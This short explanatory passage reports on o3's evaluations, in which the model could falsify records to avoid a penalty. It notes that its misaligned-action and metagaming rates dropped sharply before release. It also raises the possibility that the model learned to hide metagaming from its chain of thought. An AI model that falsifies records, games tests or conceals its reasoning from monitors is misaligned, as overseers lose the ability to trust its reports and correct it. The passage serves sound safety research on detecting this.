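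A warning sign that appears during training and then disappears can be hard to interpret. In a test where a model can falsify records to avoid a penalty, o3's rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent between the end of capabilities training and release, and its rate of metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or to leave metagaming out of its chain of thought, and OpenAI is still working on a way to tell which. A developer who sees such a fall should keep the earlier checkpoint and compare its internal readings on the same test with those of the released model.
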